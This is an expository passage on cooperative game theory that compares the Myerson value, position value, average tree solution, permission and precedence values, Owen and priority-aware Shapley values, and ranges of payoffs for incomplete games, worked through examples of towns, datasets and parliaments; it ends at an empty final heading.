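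Herings and colleagues also show that in a superadditive game, no connected coalition can earn more alone than the average tree solution gives its members. The Myerson and position values do not guarantee this. Suppose C adds nothing once A and B cooperate, so that v(ABC) is 60 instead of 120. The Myerson value then gives A 20, B 35 and C 5, so A and B get 55 together, although they could save 60 without C. The position value gives them 52.5 together. The average tree solution gives A 10, B 50 and C 0, so A and B would not gain by leaving.

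All three rules divide the same Harsanyi dividends. A coalition's dividend is its worth minus the dividends of all the smaller coalitions inside it, which is what it produces that none of its parts do. In the restricted game of the original example, A and B have a dividend of 60, B and C have 30, and all three together have the remaining 30. The table gives the shares of A, B and C in that order.

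| Dividend | Myerson value | Position value | Average tree solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B: 60 | 30, 30, 0 | 30, 30, 0 | 20, 40, 0 |
| B and C: 30 | 0, 15, 15 | 0, 15, 15 | 0, 20, 10 |
| All three: 30 | 10, 10, 10 | 7.5, 15, 7.5 | 10, 10, 10 |
| Total | 40, 55, 25 | 37.5, 60, 22.5 | 30, 70, 20 |

The Myerson value splits each coalition's dividend equally among the coalition's members. On a graph without cycles, the position value splits it in proportion to the number of links each member has inside the coalition. The average tree solution splits it in proportion to one plus the number of outsiders connected to the coalition through each member. In the coalition {A,B}, B gets twice as much as A because C is connected to the coalition through B.

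This gives players an incentive to bring in followers. If a fourth town, D, joins the network through C and contributes nothing to any coalition, the Myerson and position values give D 0 and leave the other towns' payoffs unchanged. The average tree solution also gives D 0, but it raises C's payoff from 20 to 30 and lowers A's to 22.5 and B's to 67.5.

The average tree solution does better when neighbours act as a bloc. Suppose B and C agree that neither will cooperate without the other, so A and B alone no longer save anything. Under the Myerson value, A's payoff drops from 40 to 30, and B and C together gain 10. Under the average tree solution, A still gets 30 and the bloc still gets 90. *Comparable Axiomatizations of the Myerson Value, the Restricted Banzhaf Value, Hierarchical Outcomes* (van den Brink, 2009) calls this property collusion neutrality. When every coalition can form, no rule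 satisfies it together with efficiency and the null-player axiom. On graphs without cycles, where only neighbours can collude, the average tree solution satisfies all three if the null-player axiom refers to the restricted game.

### When players need permission

A link is symmetric, but authority runs in one direction. In a permission structure, some players need approval from superiors before they can contribute. Algaba and van den Brink describe two versions. In the conjunctive version, a coalition is feasible if it contains every direct superior of each member. In the disjunctive version, one direct superior is enough. Any other coalition earns the worth of its largest feasible subset, and the payoffs are the Shapley value of the resulting restricted game.

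If A is above B and B is above C, the nonempty feasible coalitions are {A}, {A,B} and {A,B,C}. B and C can no longer save their 30 without A, because no coalition without A is feasible. The coalition {A,C} shrinks to {A} and earns 0. The conjunctive rule then gives A 50, B 50 and C 20. The disjunctive rule gives the same amounts, as it does whenever no player has more than one direct superior.

Compared with the Myerson value, A gains 10 and the other two lose 5 each, because A can now block what B and C do together. The payoffs also depend on the direction of authority. If C is at the top and A at the bottom, A gets 30, and B and C get 45 each. If B is directly above both A and C, A gets 40, B 55 and C 25, the same as under the Myerson value.

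The two versions differ once somebody has two superiors. In an example from Algaba and van den Brink, a director is above two managers, both managers are above a worker, and the worker's output is worth 1. If the worker needs both managers, all four people are indispensable and get 1/4 each. If one manager is enough, the director and the worker get 5/12 each and the managers get 1/12 each.

If one manager loses authority over the worker, that manager gets 0 in either version, and the director, the worker and the remaining manager get 1/3 each. In the conjunctive version, the worker and the remaining manager each gain 1/12, because one fewer person has to approve. In the disjunctive version, the worker and the manager who lost authority each lose 1/12, because the worker no longer has an alternative to the remaining manager. Each version therefore has its own form of Myerson's fairness condition,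 and the two forms differ in whose payoffs must change by the same amount. To choose between the versions, an analyst needs to know whether one manager's approval is enough, as well as who reports to whom.

### The families of feasible coalitions

Graphs and hierarchies both produce a family of feasible coalitions, and theorists have looked for properties that make such families easy to work with. A family is union stable if any two feasible coalitions that share a member have a feasible union. The connected coalitions of a graph form a union stable family because the shared member connects the two groups. Feasible coalitions without a shared member may not combine. For example, {A} and {C} can both be feasible when {A, C} is not.

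An antimatroid is a family of feasible coalitions that contains the empty coalition and meets two conditions. The union of any two feasible coalitions must be feasible, even if they have no members in common, and every nonempty feasible coalition must have at least one member who can leave without making it infeasible. Permission structures without circular authority satisfy both conditions. In a connected coalition of two or more players, at least two members can leave in this way. For example, either A or C can leave the three linked towns, but only C can leave in the hierarchy with A at the top.

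Antimatroids can also describe approval rules that no permission structure can. In an example from Algaba and van den Brink, each of two juniors needs the approval of any two of three seniors. If one junior's work is worth 1 and nobody else produces anything, the Shapley value of the restricted game gives that junior 1/2 and each senior 1/6.

Union stable systems cover situations in which even the smallest feasible coalition has more than two members. In another of Algaba and van den Brink's examples, a homeowner has contracted to sell only through an estate agent, and there are two possible buyers. The feasible coalitions consist of the owner, the agent and at least one buyer. No graph can produce this family, because any three connected players include a connected pair. It is not an antimatroid either, because a coalition of three is no longer feasible if anyone leaves.

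For both kinds of family, the same rule assigns a coalition the sum of the worths of the largest feasible coalitions inside it, or 0 if there are none. Union stability ensures that these parts never overlap, so no player is counted twice. The parts are the coalition's components in a graph and its single largest feasible subset in an antimatroid.

If a sale to either buyer is worth 1, the owner and the agent get 5/12 each and the buyers get 1/12 each. When one manager's approval is enough, the director and the worker also get 5/12 each and the two managers 1/12 each, because the two restricted games have the same worths. The Shapley value depends only on those worths, so it makes no difference whether a group cannot form or can form but earns 0.

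### Zero or the sum of the parts

The choice between 0 and the sum of the components' worths matters once a town can save something alone. Suppose A alone could save 30, and every other known worth stayed the same. If {A,C} is assigned the sum, its worth is 30, and the payoffs are A 55, B 40 and C 25. If it is assigned 0, the payoffs are A 50, B 50 and C 20.

The zero rule moves 5 from each of A and C to B. For the towns, the sum of the parts is better, since C's presence does not stop A from saving. The zero rule makes more sense when a group that fails a requirement has no standing.

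Béal, Deschamps and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative games with diversity constraints*, sort the players into communities and set a minimum number of members from each. A coalition that misses any of these minimums gets a worth of 0. One of their axioms requires the payoffs to depend only on the worths of coalitions that meet every minimum. They give the example of participatory budgeting in Brest, France, where the selected projects must include the highest-ranked one from each district.

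Béal and colleagues give another example, the United Nations Security Council, which has five permanent and ten non-permanent members and needs nine votes for a decision. Without a veto, each country would have 1/15 of the power. They represent the veto as a diversity requirement that a coalition include all five permanent members and at least four others. Their Diversity Shapley value is the Shapley value of the game in which coalitions that fail this requirement are worth zero. It gives each permanent member about 19.6% of the power and each non-permanent member about 0.19%.

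They also propose a Diversity Owen value, which gives every community the same total. On the Security Council, each permanent member gets 10% and each other member gets 5%. These shares are hard to believe as a measure of voting power, because a community's share no longer depends on how many of its votes are needed. The value suits a city that wants to give every district the same budget.

These zeros equal the sum of the parts. Adding members to a coalition that meets every minimum cannot make it fall short, so a coalition that falls short has no feasible parts, and the sum of its parts is also 0. The house sale has the same structure, with the owner, the agent and the buyers as three communities and a minimum of one from each.

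### Degrees of feasibility

All these rules sort coalitions into those that can form and those that cannot, but many real obstacles are a matter of degree. A rule can allow for this by reducing what players earn when the links between them are weak. *Values of games with weighted graphs* (González–Arangüena, Manuel and del Pozo, 2015) gives each link a weight, which can stand for capacity, distance, traffic or the probability that the link works. When the weights are capacities between 0 and 1, a group keeps a fraction of its dividend equal to the capacity of the weakest link on the best route connecting its members.

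Suppose the pipe between B and C has a capacity of one half and the pipe between A and B has full capacity. A and B keep their dividend of 60. The dividend of B and C and the dividend of all three each fall from 30 to 15. The total is now 90, and the Shapley value gives A 35, B 42.5 and C 12.5. If the pipe between B and C has full capacity, the payoffs equal the Myerson value. As its capacity approaches 0, they approach 30, 30 and 0, the payoffs without that link.

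Pitz and Ferraz (2026), in *Cohesion-Sensitive Power Indices*, leave the worths alone and change how much each coalition counts. They assign every coalition S a cohesion level κ(S), which is higher for groups that are more likely to form. In the simpler of their two families of rules, the weight on player i's contribution to S is

$$p_i(S)=\frac{\kappa(S\cup\{i\})^b}{\sum_{T\not\ni i}\kappa(T\cup\{i\})^b}$$

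where b > 0 sets how strongly cohesion matters. If all coalitions are equally cohesive, the result is the Banzhaf value, a plain average of a player's contributions to all coalitions of the others. The second family keeps the Shapley weights for coalition size and lets cohesion shift weight among coalitions of the same size. Neither family necessarily distributes the whole total, so the shares need rescaling if they are to add up.

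Pitz and Ferraz apply their rules to the German and French parliaments, where parties may refuse to work with a party they consider extreme. If every winning coalition that includes that party has a cohesion of 0, the party has no power, however many seats it holds. Parliaments suit this method because one can count the votes of any coalition, even one that would never form.

It is less useful when a coalition's worth is missing. The weight on B's contribution to {A,C} depends on the cohesion of the coalition B completes, {A,B,C}, and not on the cohesion of {A,C}. If all the other coalitions have equal cohesion, B's average contribution is 30 when v(AC) is 90 and 52.5 when v(AC) is 0. Setting the cohesion of {A,C} to 0 changes neither figure, so the calculation still needs a worth for a coalition that cannot form.

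## Averaging only over orders that can occur

In the road example, the two arrival orders that pass through {A,C} cannot occur. The simplest response is to drop both and average over the other four:

| Feasible order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| B, A, C | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| B, C, A | 90 | 0 | 30 |
| C, B, A | 90 | 30 | 0 |
| Sum | 240 | 90 | 150 |
| Average | 60 | 22.5 | 37.5 |

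B now has the smallest share, although it had the largest under the Myerson value, which gave A 40, B 55 and C 25. A and C have the same totals as in the six orders behind the Myerson value. B's total is 240 lower because it no longer includes what B collected by joining after A and C had formed a group without it, which they cannot do. Averaged over six orders, that 240 made up 40 of B's 55.

### The case for leaving them out

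A marginal contribution compares a group before and after somebody joins. If the first group could never have existed, nobody could have made the contribution, and it could not be checked against any record. Hellman and Peretz take this view of disconnected coalitions in a graph. They add that Myerson's sum over components implicitly assumes superadditivity, which their approach does not need. *Game Representations and Extensions of the Shapley Value* (2024) also excludes infeasible coalitions from the calculation.

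A defender of the Myerson value can reply that towns A and C save nothing without B, whether or not {A,C} counts as a coalition. The disagreement is then about whether B's contribution includes what the others would lose if B were absent, as the defender holds, or only what changed when B arrived.

Averaging over feasible orders is completion invariant, meaning that the payoffs do not depend on the worths assigned to infeasible coalitions. Each step of a feasible order leads from one feasible coalition to another, so every marginal contribution is the difference between the worths of two feasible coalitions. For example, AC is infeasible, so v(AC) can be any number without affecting the payoffs.

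A random-order value gives each arrival order a probability and pays each player their expected marginal contribution. Weber proved in 1988, as Lee, Liu and colleagues recount in *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026), that random-order values are exactly the rules that satisfy efficiency, the null-player axiom, linearity and monotonicity. Linearity is additivity plus the requirement that multiplying every worth by a constant multiplies every payoff by it. Monotonicity requires that nobody gets a negative payoff if adding players never lowers a coalition's worth.

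Suppose the worth of an infeasible coalition S goes up by one unit. Player i's payoff $x_i$ then changes by

$$\Delta x_i=\begin{cases}\ \ \Pr(S\text{ arrives first and } i \text{ is its last member}) & \text{if } i\in S\\[2pt] -\Pr(S\text{ arrives first and } i\text{ comes next}) & \text{if } i\notin S\end{cases}$$

where "S arrives first" means that all of its members come before everyone else. Adding up the changes for the members of S gives the probability that S arrives first. If that probability is positive, at least one member's payoff depends on a worth that does not exist. A random-order value is therefore completion invariant only if it gives every infeasible order a probability of zero.

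The Myerson value also does not depend on the number assigned to v(AC), but only because it replaces that number with its own. The argument above does not apply to the Myerson value because it violates the null-player axiom in the original game, and so is not a random-order value of that game.

Completion invariance does not determine the probabilities of the feasible orders. B can get anything from 0 to 60, depending on the probabilities assigned to the four orders in the table. Giving all four the same probability is a further assumption that needs its own justification.

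The approach also requires at least one feasible order. The house sale has none, because its smallest feasible coalition consists of the owner, the agent and a buyer. Hellman and Peretz handle some games without a feasible order by letting players leave as well as join. In one of their examples, five players can reach the grand coalition only if player 1 comes first, leaves once players 2 and 3 have arrived, and returns at the end. Player 1 gets credit for the change in worth at each of these three steps. If {1} and {2,3} are worth 0, while {1,2,3} and every larger feasible coalition are worth 1, player 1 receives a total of −1, even though adding players never lowers a coalition's worth.

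### Precedence constraints

Faigle and Kern worked out the averaging rule in 1992 for precedence constraints, under which some players must be present before others can join. Algaba and van den Brink (2019), in *The Shapley Value and Games with Hierarchies*, describe the model. A coalition is feasible if it contains everyone its members require, and the characteristic function covers feasible coalitions only. A feasible order, which mathematicians call a linear extension, lets each player in only after everyone that player requires. If $\Pi_D$ is the set of these orders for constraints D, the precedence Shapley value is their plain average:

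$$H_i=\frac{1}{|\Pi_D|}\sum_{\pi\in\Pi_D}\big[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\})-v(P_i^{\pi})\big]$$

If A must come before B and B before C, the only feasible order is A, B, C, so A gets 0, B 60 and C 60. The 30 that B and C can save together doesn't affect the payoffs, because they cannot start without A. If B must come before both of the others, the feasible orders are B, A, C and B, C, A, and averaging over them gives A 75, B 0 and C 45.

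A permission structure with B above A and C has the same feasible coalitions, but the permission rule gave A 40, B 55 and C 25. That rule assigns the infeasible coalition {A,C} a worth of 0 and then credits B with 120 for joining it. The precedence value excludes that step. B always comes first, so it receives only the 0 it can save alone.

Harsanyi dividends make the rule easier to follow. A coalition's dividend appears only once the coalition is complete, so in any one order it goes to the member who arrives last. Let $h_i(S)$ be the share of feasible orders in which i is the last member of S to arrive, which Faigle and Kern call i's hierarchical strength in S. If Δ(S) is the dividend of S, then

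$$H_i=\sum_{S\ni i}h_i(S)\,\Delta(S)$$

where the sum runs over feasible coalitions. Faigle and Kern proved that this is the only rule that satisfies efficiency, linearity, the null-player axiom and a fourth condition, which replaces symmetry. If a project is worth 1 with all the members of S and nothing otherwise, the members must divide the 1 in proportion to their hierarchical strength. Anyone who doubts the rule will probably doubt this condition first, because it comes close to restating the formula.

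*Hodge decomposition and the Shapley value of a cooperative game* (2017) raises a practical objection, that the number of orders grows factorially. One can avoid listing them by counting. Let a(S) be the number of feasible orders in which the members of S can arrive, and let b(S) be the number of feasible ways for everyone else to follow. Then

$$H_i=\sum_{S}\frac{a(S)\,b(S\cup\{i\})}{a(N)}\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

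where the sum covers feasible coalitions S that i can join. To find a(S), one adds up a(S∖{j}) over the members j who could have arrived last, starting from the empty coalition. The b's come from the same procedure run downwards from the grand coalition. The work then grows with the number of feasible coalitions, and the formula holds for the connected coalitions of a graph as well.

Kroupa, Vannucci and Votroubek (2022), in *Values of Games for Information Decomposition*, study how to divide the information that several input variables carry about a target, an application in which this makes a large difference. The players are sets of variables, and a set can enter only after all of its subsets. If the target is whether two random bits differ, neither bit alone gives any information about it, but together they determine it, so the credit should go to the pair. With four variables, there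 are 16 players and at least 1.5 million feasible orders, but only 168 of the 65,536 coalitions are feasible. The method is still limited by the number of feasible coalitions, which rises to 7,581 with five variables and more than 7.8 million with six.

### Players who add nothing but change the shares

Giving every feasible order the same probability has an awkward side effect. Algaba and van den Brink discuss a game with four players, in which player 3 can join only after players 1 and 2, and player 4 only after player 2. A coalition is worth 1 if it contains players 1, 2 and 4, and 0 otherwise. Player 4 completes this group in four of the five feasible orders and player 1 in the other, so players 1 to 4 receive 1/5, 0, 0 and 4/5 respectively.

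Player 3 contributes nothing, and nobody depends on player 3. Without player 3, only three feasible orders remain, and player 1 gets 1/3 and player 4 gets 2/3. Player 3's presence lowers player 1's share because player 1 must come before player 3 and so tends to arrive earlier. Suppose instead that players 1 and 2 are both essential to a result worth 1, and player 1 has a chain of successors who add nothing. With m players in total, player 1 gets 1/m and player 2 gets the rest, so a long enough chain leaves player 1 with almost nothing.

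The same thing happens on graphs. When the fourth town, D, again joins the road beyond C, it adds nothing and leaves the Myerson and position values of the others unchanged. Averaging over connected orders also gives D nothing, but D's arrival raises A's payoff from 60 to 75 and lowers C's from 37.5 to 22.5, while B's stays at 22.5. There are now eight connected orders, and C or D comes first in four of them.

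Algaba and van den Brink prefer a correction called the hierarchical solution, which divides each coalition's dividend using only the orders of that coalition's own members. In the four-player example, it gives 1/3 to player 1 and 2/3 to player 4, with or without player 3. It keeps completion invariance because it still uses only feasible worths. Its uniqueness proof also needs a weaker assumption about hierarchical strength, which applies only when every player is essential. This correction seems worth making whenever the list of players is partly arbitrary, as it is when an analyst decides which processing steps to count.

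### Groups whose members arrive together

Owen's value, from 1977, restricts the orders because the players belong to groups, such as trade unions or party blocs, whose members arrive one directly after another. Owen's groups share the worth of the grand coalition, whereas Aumann and Dreze's each divide only their own worth. Harald Wiese (2010), in his lecture slides *Applied cooperative game theory*, works out a case in which players 1 and 2 form a group and player 3 can earn 1 with either of them. Players 1 and 2 each get 1/4, compared with 1/6 under the Shapley value, so they gain by acting together.

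If A and B form one group and C the other, and v(AC) is 90 as in the completed game, the calculation is:

| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| B, A, C | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| C, A, B | 90 | 30 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 90 | 30 | 0 |
| Average | 60 | 30 | 30 |

The order C, A, B still passes through {A,C}. Together, these four orders pass through every coalition of the three towns, so computing the Owen value requires all the worths that the Shapley value requires. Increasing v(AC) by one unit raises A's payoff by 1/4 and lowers B's by the same amount. If v(AC) were 0, A would get 37.5 and B 52.5. Groups specify who acts together rather than who can form a coalition, and they do not supply the missing worth in the road example.

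In larger games, the groups do rule out many coalitions, because the calculation uses only those made up of whole groups plus part of at most one other group. Twenty players in four groups of five have 976 such coalitions, counting the empty one, out of more than a million. If the infeasible coalitions are those that mix parts of several groups, the Owen value is completion invariant.

Winter extended Owen's idea to groups within groups, such as teams within divisions. The members of a team then arrive together, and so do the teams of a division. If eight players form two divisions, each with two teams of two, only 128 of the 40,320 arrival orders keep both the teams and the divisions together. These orders produce 44 of the 256 coalitions. If only the divisions had to stay together, there would be 1,152 orders and 60 coalitions. Besner (2020), who calls this rule the Shapley levels value,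 shows that such nesting can reduce the computation from exponential to polynomial time under ordinary conditions.

Choosing groups again requires an assumption about fairness. *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value* (2025) notes that Owen used five axioms, and Wiese points out that the usual four are not enough if symmetry applies only within groups. The additional axiom applies symmetry to whole groups, so a group of one has the same standing as a group of five.

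### Putting weights on the orders

Weighted Shapley values drop the assumption that all orders are equally likely. Each player i has a positive weight $λ_i$. A player fills the last place in the order with probability proportional to their weight, and the same rule then fills each earlier place from the players who remain. If a result requires every member of a group T, the last of them to arrive gets the credit, and player i is last with probability $λ_i$ divided by the total weight of T. Two partners who are both required and have weights 2 and 1 therefore get 2/3 and 1/3 of the credit.

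Kalai and Samet developed these values in the 1980s, and Nowak and Radzik gave further axioms for them in 1995. Their version allows precedence constraints only if the players fall into layers, with everyone in one layer ahead of everyone in the next. Zheng and colleagues' Asymmetric Data Shapley uses such layers for data, and Asymmetric Shapley Values use them for model features.

The Priority-Aware Shapley Value of Lee and colleagues combines weights with any precedence constraints that contain no cycle. Let $S_t$ be the set of the first t players in an order π, and let $M(S_t)$ be those members of $S_t$ whom no other member requires. These are the players who could have arrived last. The probability of a feasible order is

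$$p(\pi)\ \propto\ \prod_{t=1}^{n}\frac{\lambda_{\pi_t}\,|M(S_t)|}{\sum_{k\in M(S_t)}\lambda_k}$$

and an infeasible order has probability 0. Without the factor $|M(S_t)|$, this would be ordinary backward drawing. Suppose dataset 2 is derived from dataset 1, and dataset 3 is independent of both. The feasible orders are 1, 2, 3; then 1, 3, 2; and 3, 1, 2. With equal weights, backward drawing puts dataset 3 last half the time, and the rest of the order is then forced. The other two orders have probability 1/4 each. The additional factor corrects this imbalance, so that equal weights give each order 1/3 and the result is Faigle and Kern's value.

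| Order | Equal weights | Dataset 3 has weight 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |

A larger weight makes a player arrive later on average. Lee and colleagues intend larger weights for contributors who are less trusted, more expensive or legally riskier, so that their credit depends on what they add to a group that already has better sources.

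Their axioms add maximal support to Weber's four. Under maximal support, if a result requires exactly the members of a feasible coalition T, any member whom another member requires must get nothing. Given Weber's four axioms, this is equivalent to completion invariance, since each holds only if every order with positive probability is feasible. Completion invariance is easier to accept because it doesn't directly specify who deserves credit.

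Three conditions then determine the probabilities. First, p(π) must be a product of one term for each $S_t$, and each term must be the product of a factor that depends only on the constraints and a factor that chooses who comes last. Second, any two eligible players' chances of coming last must be in the ratio of their weights, so the choice factor must be $λ_i$ divided by the total weight of $M(S_t)$. Third, equal weights must make all feasible orders equally likely. The choice factors are then $1/|M(S_t)|$, and the remaining factors must cancel them, which produces the formula above. The product form is a modelling choice that keeps the computation manageable. It has little to do with fairness, so the uniqueness theorem is a weaker moral justification than Shapley's.

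Sampling from this distribution is fairly simple. Every player's own weight appears exactly once in the product, whatever the order, so these weights cancel, leaving

$$p(\pi)\ \propto\ \prod_{t=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\bar\lambda(S_t)}$$

where $\barλ(S_t)$ is the average weight of the players in $M(S_t)$. Swapping the players in places k and k + 1 changes only one of these sets, $S_k$. If $S'_k$ is the set after the swap, the new order is $\barλ(S_k)/\barλ(S'_k)$ times as likely as the old one.

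The sampler starts from any feasible order and repeatedly picks two neighbours at random. If one requires the other, it leaves them in place. Otherwise, it always swaps them if the ratio is at least 1, and swaps them with probability equal to the ratio if it is less than 1. For example, with weight 2 on dataset 3, the sampler accepts a move from 1, 2, 3 to 1, 3, 2 with probability 1/1.5 = 2/3, which is the ratio of 1/3 to 1/2 in the table. After enough swaps, it visits each order about as often as the formula gives.

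The swaps don't require computing any worths. Lee and colleagues tested the chain on four kinds of artificial constraints, and the number of swaps it needed grew roughly with the square of the number of players, even with weights ranging from 1 to 1,024. On a game with known values, a few hundred sampled orders gave a small error, and the method could handle 8,192 players. But the worths in that game were quick to compute. With 800 data points, 300 orders can require up to 240,000 worths, and if each one is a training run, computing them will take far more computation than the sampling.

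A weight cannot override a precedence constraint. As dataset 3's weight grows without limit, the probability of the order 1, 2, 3 approaches 1, which in the limit has the same effect as requiring dataset 3 to come last. For a player with successors, an extreme weight may not correspond to any fixed set of new constraints, because the weight matters only when that player is eligible for the place being filled. Lee and colleagues recommend varying one player's weight at a time to find which payoffs depend heavily on it.

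### Priorities that conflict or come in degrees

Some priorities are too uncertain to justify ruling out an order. *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, which in 2026 treated papers from before March 1 as prior work and later ones as concurrent. Two papers posted a day apart can therefore be classified differently. Priorities can also form a cycle that no order can fully respect, as when most people prefer model 1 to model 2, model 2 to model 3 and model 3 to model 1.

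The generalized value replaces the prohibition with a penalty. A number $ω_{ij}$ ≥ 0 measures how strongly i should come before j, and V(π) is the sum of the numbers for all pairs that π puts the wrong way round. If the players have equal weights, the probability of an order is

$$p(\pi)\ \propto\ e^{-\beta V(\pi)}$$

where β ≥ 0 sets how severe the penalty is. If β is 0, all orders are equally likely and the result is the Shapley value. If the priorities contain no cycle, raising β without limit leads back to Faigle and Kern's value.

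When the preferences form a cycle, the most likely orders are those with the lowest penalty. Suppose the three preferences have strengths 3, 2 and 1. The order 1, 2, 3 violates only the weakest preference and has a penalty of 1, while every other order has a penalty of at least 2. For large β, the order 1, 2, 3 therefore has nearly all the probability. If the strengths are equal, the orders 1, 2, 3; 2, 3, 1; and 3, 1, 2 tie for the lowest penalty.

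With unequal weights, the formula keeps the same shape as before:

$$p(\pi)\ \propto\ e^{-\beta V(\pi)}\prod_{t=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\tilde\lambda(S_t)}$$

Now $\tildeλ(S_t)$ is an average over all the members of $S_t$, in which each member counts less the more priorities it would violate by coming last in that set. The maximal support axiom is dropped, the ratio of two players' chances now depends on their violations as well as their weights, and a new axiom requires equal weights to produce the exponential formula. This formula gives the maximum-entropy distribution for a given expected violation, which means it adds the fewest further assumptions. The sampler still swaps neighbours, but when $a$ stands just before $b$, the acceptance ratio for swapping them is multiplied by $e^{-β(ω_{ab}-ω_{ba})}$.

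With this flexibility, the rule is no longer completion invariant. At any finite β, every order has a positive probability, so every coalition's worth affects somebody's payoff. If player 1 should come before player 2 with a strength of 1 and β is 3, the reverse order still has a probability of about 5%, and using it requires a worth for player 2 alone. A cycle among three players can have the same effect even as β goes to infinity, because the three tied orders together pass through every coalition of those players. The generalized value therefore suits only games in which every coalition has a worth that can be evaluated, such as the ensembles of language models to which Lee and colleagues apply it.

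### Late complements and early substitutes

Giving each dividend to the last arrival raises that player's share when the players complement each other, because their joint dividend is positive, and lowers it when they are substitutes, because their joint dividend is negative. For example, two suppliers who can each do the whole of a job worth 1 have individual dividends of 1 and a joint dividend of −1, so the earlier one gets 1 and the later one gets 0.

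In one game with the three datasets, a model works only with all three, and in the other, any one is enough. The full set is worth 1 in both games, and the Shapley value gives each dataset 1/3.

| Game | Weight of dataset 3 | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three essential | 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| All three essential | 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Any one enough | 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
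| Any one enough | 2 | 5/6 | 0 | 1/6 |

The original dataset gets nothing in the first game, and the derived dataset gets nothing in the second. Doubling the weight of dataset 3 raises its payoff in one game and halves it in the other, so an analyst who uses weights to penalise risky data could reward it instead. Lee and colleagues simulate the generalized value using the same two kinds of game, with randomly chosen groups of players. Late arrivals get more when a game requires every member of a group, and early arrivals get more when it requires only one member.

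The defence of letting credit depend on production order is that a copy adds nothing when it appears. If dataset 2 is a copy of dataset 1, the Shapley value splits the credit equally between them, and with nine copies the original would keep only a tenth. Lee and colleagues call this a copier attack and argue that all the credit should go to the originator. By the same reasoning, the division of credit between two people who claim a discovery should depend heavily on whether one built on the other's work or they reached it independently. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* therefore treats sensitivity to the order as desirable, provided that somebody has checked the order.

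This is persuasive for substitutes, where the later contributor could draw on the earlier work and added nothing to it. It is harder to defend for complements. The original dataset may have had no value until the others arrived, but they had no value without it either. In the order A, B, C, town A gets 0, although the other two would save only 30 without it, and nothing if they needed A to start. A town that foresaw this would refuse to go first. The payoffs can describe how the total grew at each step, but offering them to the participants could stop the project before it began.

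The defence also works only if production has an order. Precedence constraints can supply one, but the links between the towns do not, since any of the three could come first. When the three players in a line earn 1 only if all of them cooperate, the middle player can never arrive last, because the two ends cannot form a group without that player. Averaging over the connected orders therefore gives the ends 1/2 each and the middle 0, whereas the Myerson value gives each player 1/3. In a star of 20 players, the hub must arrive first or second in every feasible order, so it gets no share in the dividend of any coalition of three or more. The hub loses this credit because the others cannot connect without it, even if it was the last to sign up.

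## Treating missing worths as unknown

Leaving out the orders that pass through {A,C} makes sense if A and C can never work as a pair. But if the two towns could share a main along another route and nobody has done the engineering study, the pair has a worth that we don't know. A defensible answer is then a range of payoffs, or a single estimate stated with its assumptions.

### Incomplete games and their completions

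An incomplete game consists of the players, a family K of coalitions whose worths are known, and a function v that gives those worths. A completion w assigns worths to the remaining coalitions and keeps w(S) = v(S) for every S in K. Willson introduced incomplete games in 1993, along with a version of the Shapley value for them, as Bok and Černý (2021) recount in *1-convex extensions of partially defined cooperative games and the average value*.

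To limit the completions, one assumes that the true game belongs to a certain class. Superadditivity is the weakest of the three assumptions used most often for joint gains. Convexity requires

$$v(S)+v(T)\le v(S\cup T)+v(S\cap T)$$

for all coalitions S and T, which means that a player adds at least as much to a larger coalition as to any smaller one inside it. A positive game has no negative Harsanyi dividends. Every positive game is convex, and every convex game is superadditive.

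If v(AC) = x, the Shapley value of the three towns is

$$\phi_A=40+\frac{x}{6},\qquad \phi_B=55-\frac{x}{3},\qquad \phi_C=25+\frac{x}{6}$$

Setting x = 0 gives the Myerson value. If the game is superadditive, x can be anything from 0, the total A and C earn separately, to 120, the total they earn with B. If the game is also convex, x is at most 60, because C adds 60 to A and B together and can't add more than that to A alone. If the game is positive, no dividend is negative. The dividend of {A,C} is x, and it adds up to 30 with the dividend of all three towns, so x is at most 30.

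| Assumption | x | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superadditive | 0 to 120 | 40 to 60 | 15 to 55 | 25 to 45 |
| Convex | 0 to 60 | 40 to 50 | 35 to 55 | 25 to 35 |
| Positive | 0 to 30 | 40 to 45 | 45 to 55 | 25 to 30 |

A's 60 and B's 55 cannot both be right, because all three payoffs depend on the same x. The Myerson value gives B the highest payoff in its range and gives A and C the lowest in theirs. This is easy to defend when A and C cannot cooperate, but much harder when nobody has checked what they could achieve together.

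A stronger assumption gives a narrower range, but that range may exclude the true value. If x is really 90, B's Shapley value is 25, well below the 35 to 55 that convexity allows. Nobody could detect this error from the seven known worths, because they are consistent with a convex game. Anyone who assumes convexity needs a reason from outside the figures, such as knowledge of how pipes and pumping costs work.

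The superadditive range is safer, but for B it spans a third of the total. The towns could still settle part of the division by paying out the guaranteed minimums of 40, 15 and 25 immediately and holding back the remaining 40 until somebody studies {A,C}.

### What a few known worths can settle

As more worths go missing, the ranges soon become too wide to use. Černý studied games in which only the worths of single players and the grand coalition are known. Even if such a game is convex, its Shapley value could be any division that gives each player at least their solo worth. If nobody had studied any pair of towns, B could get anything from 0 to 120. Assuming the game is positive narrows this range, because any dividend beyond the solo worths is shared equally by at least two players, so no town could get more than 60.

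Knowing the worths of more coalitions doesn't always help much. Černý and Grabisch derived the possible Shapley values for games in which we know only the worths of coalitions that include one particular player. If that player is B, we know v(B), v(AB), v(BC) and v(ABC), but not what A and C can save alone or together.

B gets the most, 55 again, if the others save nothing without it. It gets the least, 0, if every coalition saves as much without B as with it, because B then adds nothing. In that case, A saves 60 alone, C saves 30 alone, and the two together save 120.

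Černý and Grabisch prove that if the known worths are consistent with a positive game, the informed player's range is the same whether we assume that the game is positive or only that adding players never lowers a worth. B therefore gets between 0 and 55 under either assumption. This is because B knows what each coalition earns once B joins, but not what the others would earn without B. Stronger assumptions do narrow the other players' ranges, though only slightly in this example. A's range is 40 to 80 under the weaker assumption and 40 to 75 under the stronger one.

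### Averaging over completions

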